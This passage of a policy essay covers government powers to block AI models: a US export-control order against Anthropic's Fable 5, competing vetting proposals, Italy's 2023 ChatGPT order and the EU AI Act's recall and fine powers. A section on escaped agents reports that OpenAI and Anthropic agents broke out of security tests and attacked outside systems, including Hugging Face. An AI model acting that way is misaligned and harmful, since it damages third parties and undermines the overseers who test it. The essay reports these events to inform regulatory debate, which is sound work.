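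The legal basis was doubtful as well. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but never one so broad. One of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that covered the British and the Dutch. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers, not the model's weights. The department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department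 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and a bill to let it control such access was still before Congress.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. An order can therefore achieve its purpose before any judge rules on whether it was lawful. Gellhorn found something similar with companies that gave in to threats of publicity.

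Congress did not learn much more about the order. On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

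Officials can be right to order a shutdown before the evidence is complete. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day offline costs $50 million, and that officials see a 5 per cent chance of the fault causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $250 million, enough to justify five days offline. If two days of testing reduce the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected damage falls to $25 million, and one more day offline costs twice as much as it saves. On these figures, a shutdown that was justified on Friday night was no longer justified by Sunday. Reviewing an emergency order quickly is therefore more important than having perfect evidence at the start. The Food and Drug Administration has to offer a hearing within two days when it orders a company to stop distributing food, whereas Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days.

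### Rules for the next order

Critics of the order disagree about what should replace it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would keep emergency orders but set rules for them. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants the government to require vetting before any frontier model is released to the public. Anthropic (2026) published its own plan, the Advanced AI Framework, in the same month as the order. The table also includes the Frontier Act, the bill introduced in Congress in July, as Sexton describes it.

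| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for blocking a model | Main limit on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | The Commerce Department, after a written finding by CAISI | Broad, continuing harm, judged by published criteria | Congress sees the finding within 48 hours; the order ends after 30 days without new evidence |
| Sexton | CAISI, or private auditors with a government licence | The model fails a safety review before release | Decisions have a time limit and are reversible where possible |
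| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary, after a private auditor's report | An imminent catastrophic risk | An auditor has to find the risk first |
| Anthropic | A government agency, or a court if lawmakers prefer | One of four listed violations | Optional safeguards, such as equal treatment of developers and fast judicial review |

The Atlantic Council's rules would have changed the Fable 5 case mostly by making it public. Anthropic could have contested a written finding, and Congress would have seen the evidence within two days. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, since the order lasted 18 days. Even a week would have been too long on the invented figures above.

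Sexton argues that Americans already accept government checks on cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that the White House already decides which models come out, but without rules. CAISI would need at least $100 million a year to check models, compared with the $15 million Sexton says it has. Sexton concedes that agencies can take years over decisions while developers release models every few months, and that a president could misuse a formal power to block releases. Private auditors might be quicker and less political, but the developers would pay them, so they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. Sexton also objects that the Frontier Act would not require anyone to decide, before a launch, whether a model should be blocked.

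The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes vetting AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs, because it expects a gatekeeper to punish companies the government dislikes and to fall under the influence of the largest developers. The R Street Institute, which also favours free markets, argues that any government can now use the Fable 5 method against any developer without demonstrating harm, and that foreign customers have learned that Washington can cut off an American model overnight. It notes that Trump's executive order of 2 June, which invited developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing; ten days later the administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

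Those objections apply more strongly to the existing arrangement than to the one Sexton proposes. Cato calls the informal system worse than formal licensing, because a licensing agency has to give reasons that a company can challenge. Cato wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly concludes that without legislation the government can control AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions". The critics mostly agree that a statute should govern these orders, but they differ over whether the government should have to approve every frontier model or intervene only when something goes wrong.

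There was still no clear public standard by September. The executive order had told agencies to design the voluntary testing scheme by August, using secret benchmarks to decide which models it covers. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked the President to publish the scheme. They argued that a scheme known only to the largest developers puts smaller ones at a disadvantage.

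### Anthropic's plan for blocking its own models

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, does not allow the evaluator to block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts four or five such companies, including Anthropic. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI, and AI that automates research in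 ways that worsen the other three. They would have to publish the results and hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review.

Anthropic gives lawmakers a range of options for a power to block releases. In one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, or if its evaluator was biased, unqualified, or given too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. It might have to ask a court for all of these. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse if no court upheld it within a set period.

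One suggested safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. It would have ruled out the Fable 5 order, because an outsider found the fault after the launch and neither Anthropic nor its testers considered it a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic can argue that the order was a mistake and should have been ruled out. But the same rule would protect a developer whose evaluator had missed a real danger, at least until someone persuaded the evaluator otherwise. Much therefore depends on who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop around for lenient evaluators and suggests that an agency could rate them and assign the best ones at random.

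### Will companies share less with testers?

If a test result can lead to a shutdown, a developer has a reason not to let anyone run the test. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can trigger enforcement. At an invented cost of $50 million a day, an 18-day shutdown costs $900 million. If a developer bears that whole cost and thinks showing CAISI a result has a 2 per cent chance of causing such a shutdown, the expected cost of sharing is $18 million. The developer will share the result only if CAISI's help is worth more than that.

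So far the order seems to have increased the government's access to models. Anthropic promised the government more testing than before, and OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials before its launch. One person familiar with the case told Axios that companies would not defy the White House again. Kessler made the threat explicit when he told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme.

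However, it is easier to check whether a developer has given access to a model than whether it has been candid about it. A developer can hand over a model on time and keep quiet about an ambiguous result, or avoid running an experiment whose result it would have to share. Adam Thierer of R Street and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute expect unexplained orders to make companies delay new models (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*). More testing would be worth the delay only if the model is dangerous, and developers who do not know the government's criteria cannot tell which models need it.

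The order gave some people outside the developer a new reason to report faults. A company that reports a flaw in a competitor's model may now get that model taken off the market. Rivals have the skill and the motive to look for flaws, so this could greatly increase the probability of discovery, which is part of p in the deterrence inequality. It could also lead to exaggerated reports, and a government that acts within a day has little time to distinguish them from accurate ones. However, an independent researcher who wants a flaw fixed but also uses the model every day might hesitate to report it if doing so could get the model switched off worldwide.

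One way to reduce the problem is to make sharing compulsory, so that staying silent is itself a violation. Peloton broke its duty to report, but the US Consumer Product Safety Commission could at least fine it for that. Another way is to separate testing from enforcement, as the British committee proposed for AISI. The Atlantic Council's plan separates them only partly. The Commerce Department would act only on a written finding from CAISI, which would give developers a reason to fear CAISI's opinion. The plan is meant to solve this with a threshold for review that does not depend on what companies volunteer.

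### Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023

Three years earlier, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. In its published reasons, the Garante said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training its models on so much of it, and did not check whether users were children. A bug had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days before the order. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the day after the order.

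On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April, four weeks after the block. It explained more fully how it trained its models, gave people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The Garante also required a plan for proper age checks later in the year.

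The Italian order lasted about ten days longer than the American one, but anyone could read what OpenAI had done wrong and what it had to change. The Italian case was easier to discuss openly because revealing that a privacy notice is missing doesn't help criminals. Neither government limited its order to the fault. The Garante's list of required changes also helped people outside Italy, because OpenAI extended the objection form to the rest of Europe, although it could have offered the form only to Italians.

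The Garante finished its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, 20 months after the temporary order had led OpenAI to change the product. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The Garante could act because ChatGPT used personal data, but it had no general power over dangerous models. The European Commission has had such a power since 2 August 2026 under the EU's AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

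The Act lays out the Commission's powers in a sequence, though it does not have to use every step:

- It can demand documents and information from the provider.
- If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access to the model, including source code.
- It can request that the provider comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, reduce that risk.
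- It can request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
- It can fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider that refuses a request can be fined. A determined company could still keep its model on sale and pay the fine, whereas defying Lutnick's letter could have been a crime. The provider also gets protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The AI Office can open a dialogue before asking for a measure, and the Commission can make a provider's offer binding instead of imposing its own measure. Before it fines a company, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and let the company reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

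If the hypothetical developer in the first section has revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. If exposure always led to that fine, the expected loss from an early release would rise from $300 million to 0.3 × ($1 billion + $600 million), or $480 million, and the developer would hold the model back. If only half of exposures led to it, the expected loss would be $390 million, just below the $400 million gain, and the developer would release the model. To deter this developer, the Commission would have to impose the maximum fine in at least 56 per cent of the cases that become public.

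The Commission has no comparable record, because it has not yet used its powers to fine developers or recall a model. It also has to decide how much risk is too much. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticises the Act for requiring developers to reduce serious risks without saying by how much or how anyone will measure it. A developer that receives a recall request could therefore argue that it had already done enough. AISI lacks a pass mark too, but a court may eventually set one for the Act.

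A recall would also cover only the EU market, whereas Lutnick's letter applied worldwide because it bound an American company and covered foreigners everywhere. Like a British order, a recall would not stop attackers abroad from using the model, and it would not affect copies of an open-weight model.

### Escaped agents and the research exemption

The first test of these powers involves models that were not on sale. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The Financial Express reports that both companies briefed the Commission just before its powers took effect. The Commission was hiring 38 more people for the AI Office and opening a channel for whistleblowers (Fortune, 2026).

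In October, after a meeting with the AI Act's scientific panel, the Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information. It received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers changed their risk assessments afterwards.

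The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Some lawyers say this exemption covers everything the agents did. MLex (2026) reports that the incidents led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the Act needs amending.

A Commission official offered a narrower reading, saying that the rules do not apply while a model is being tested but do apply once it leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This makes sense as policy, since an attack does the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. The text supports it less clearly, because the exemption depends on whether the model had reached the market, not where it had effects. The Act does exclude "testing in real world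 conditions" from the exemption, but an accidental escape is hard to describe as a test of that kind.

The Commission could also argue that if the escapes showed that the companies' risk assessments were poor, it can pursue that failure without claiming that the escaped models themselves fell under the Act. Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess risks from development as well as use, and both companies already had such models on the European market. Bloomberg's sources described the case in similar terms. This argument fits the Act's text better, but it makes a fine more likely than a recall, since there would be no unsafe product to take off the market.

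Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so formal proceedings would also strain relations with the United States. No developer will take the threat of a recall seriously unless the Commission is willing to accept that strain.

### Does an unused power strengthen criticism?

An official power can influence a company without an order, even before it takes effect. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesman responded that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. At about the same time, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model. A developer that will soon have to comply loses little by complying early, though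 OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as wanting to look more helpful than Anthropic.

Public criticism gains from what might happen after a fault is exposed. Suppose a suspension would cost the hypothetical developer $900 million on top of the $1 billion in lost business. The developer would hold its model back if it thought more than 37 per cent of exposures would end in a suspension. An American developer might well have believed that in July 2026, but one looking only at the Commission's record in December would probably put the chance much lower.

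The American threat is more credible because officials have carried it out, but it gives outside criticism little force because nobody knows which findings would lead to another order. A developer facing a damaging report from AISI or Gray Swan cannot tell whether Washington will ignore it or shut the model down the same day, so its best protection may be good relations with the White House rather than a safer model. The European power is less credible, but its grounds and procedure are public. Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a systemic risk, and the office can then evaluate the model. If the Commission usually acted on these alerts, one would worry a developer more than the same criticism in a newspaper.

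A regulator's past enforcement does not guarantee deterrence either. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other matters, and Grok's edit button appeared on the site later that month.
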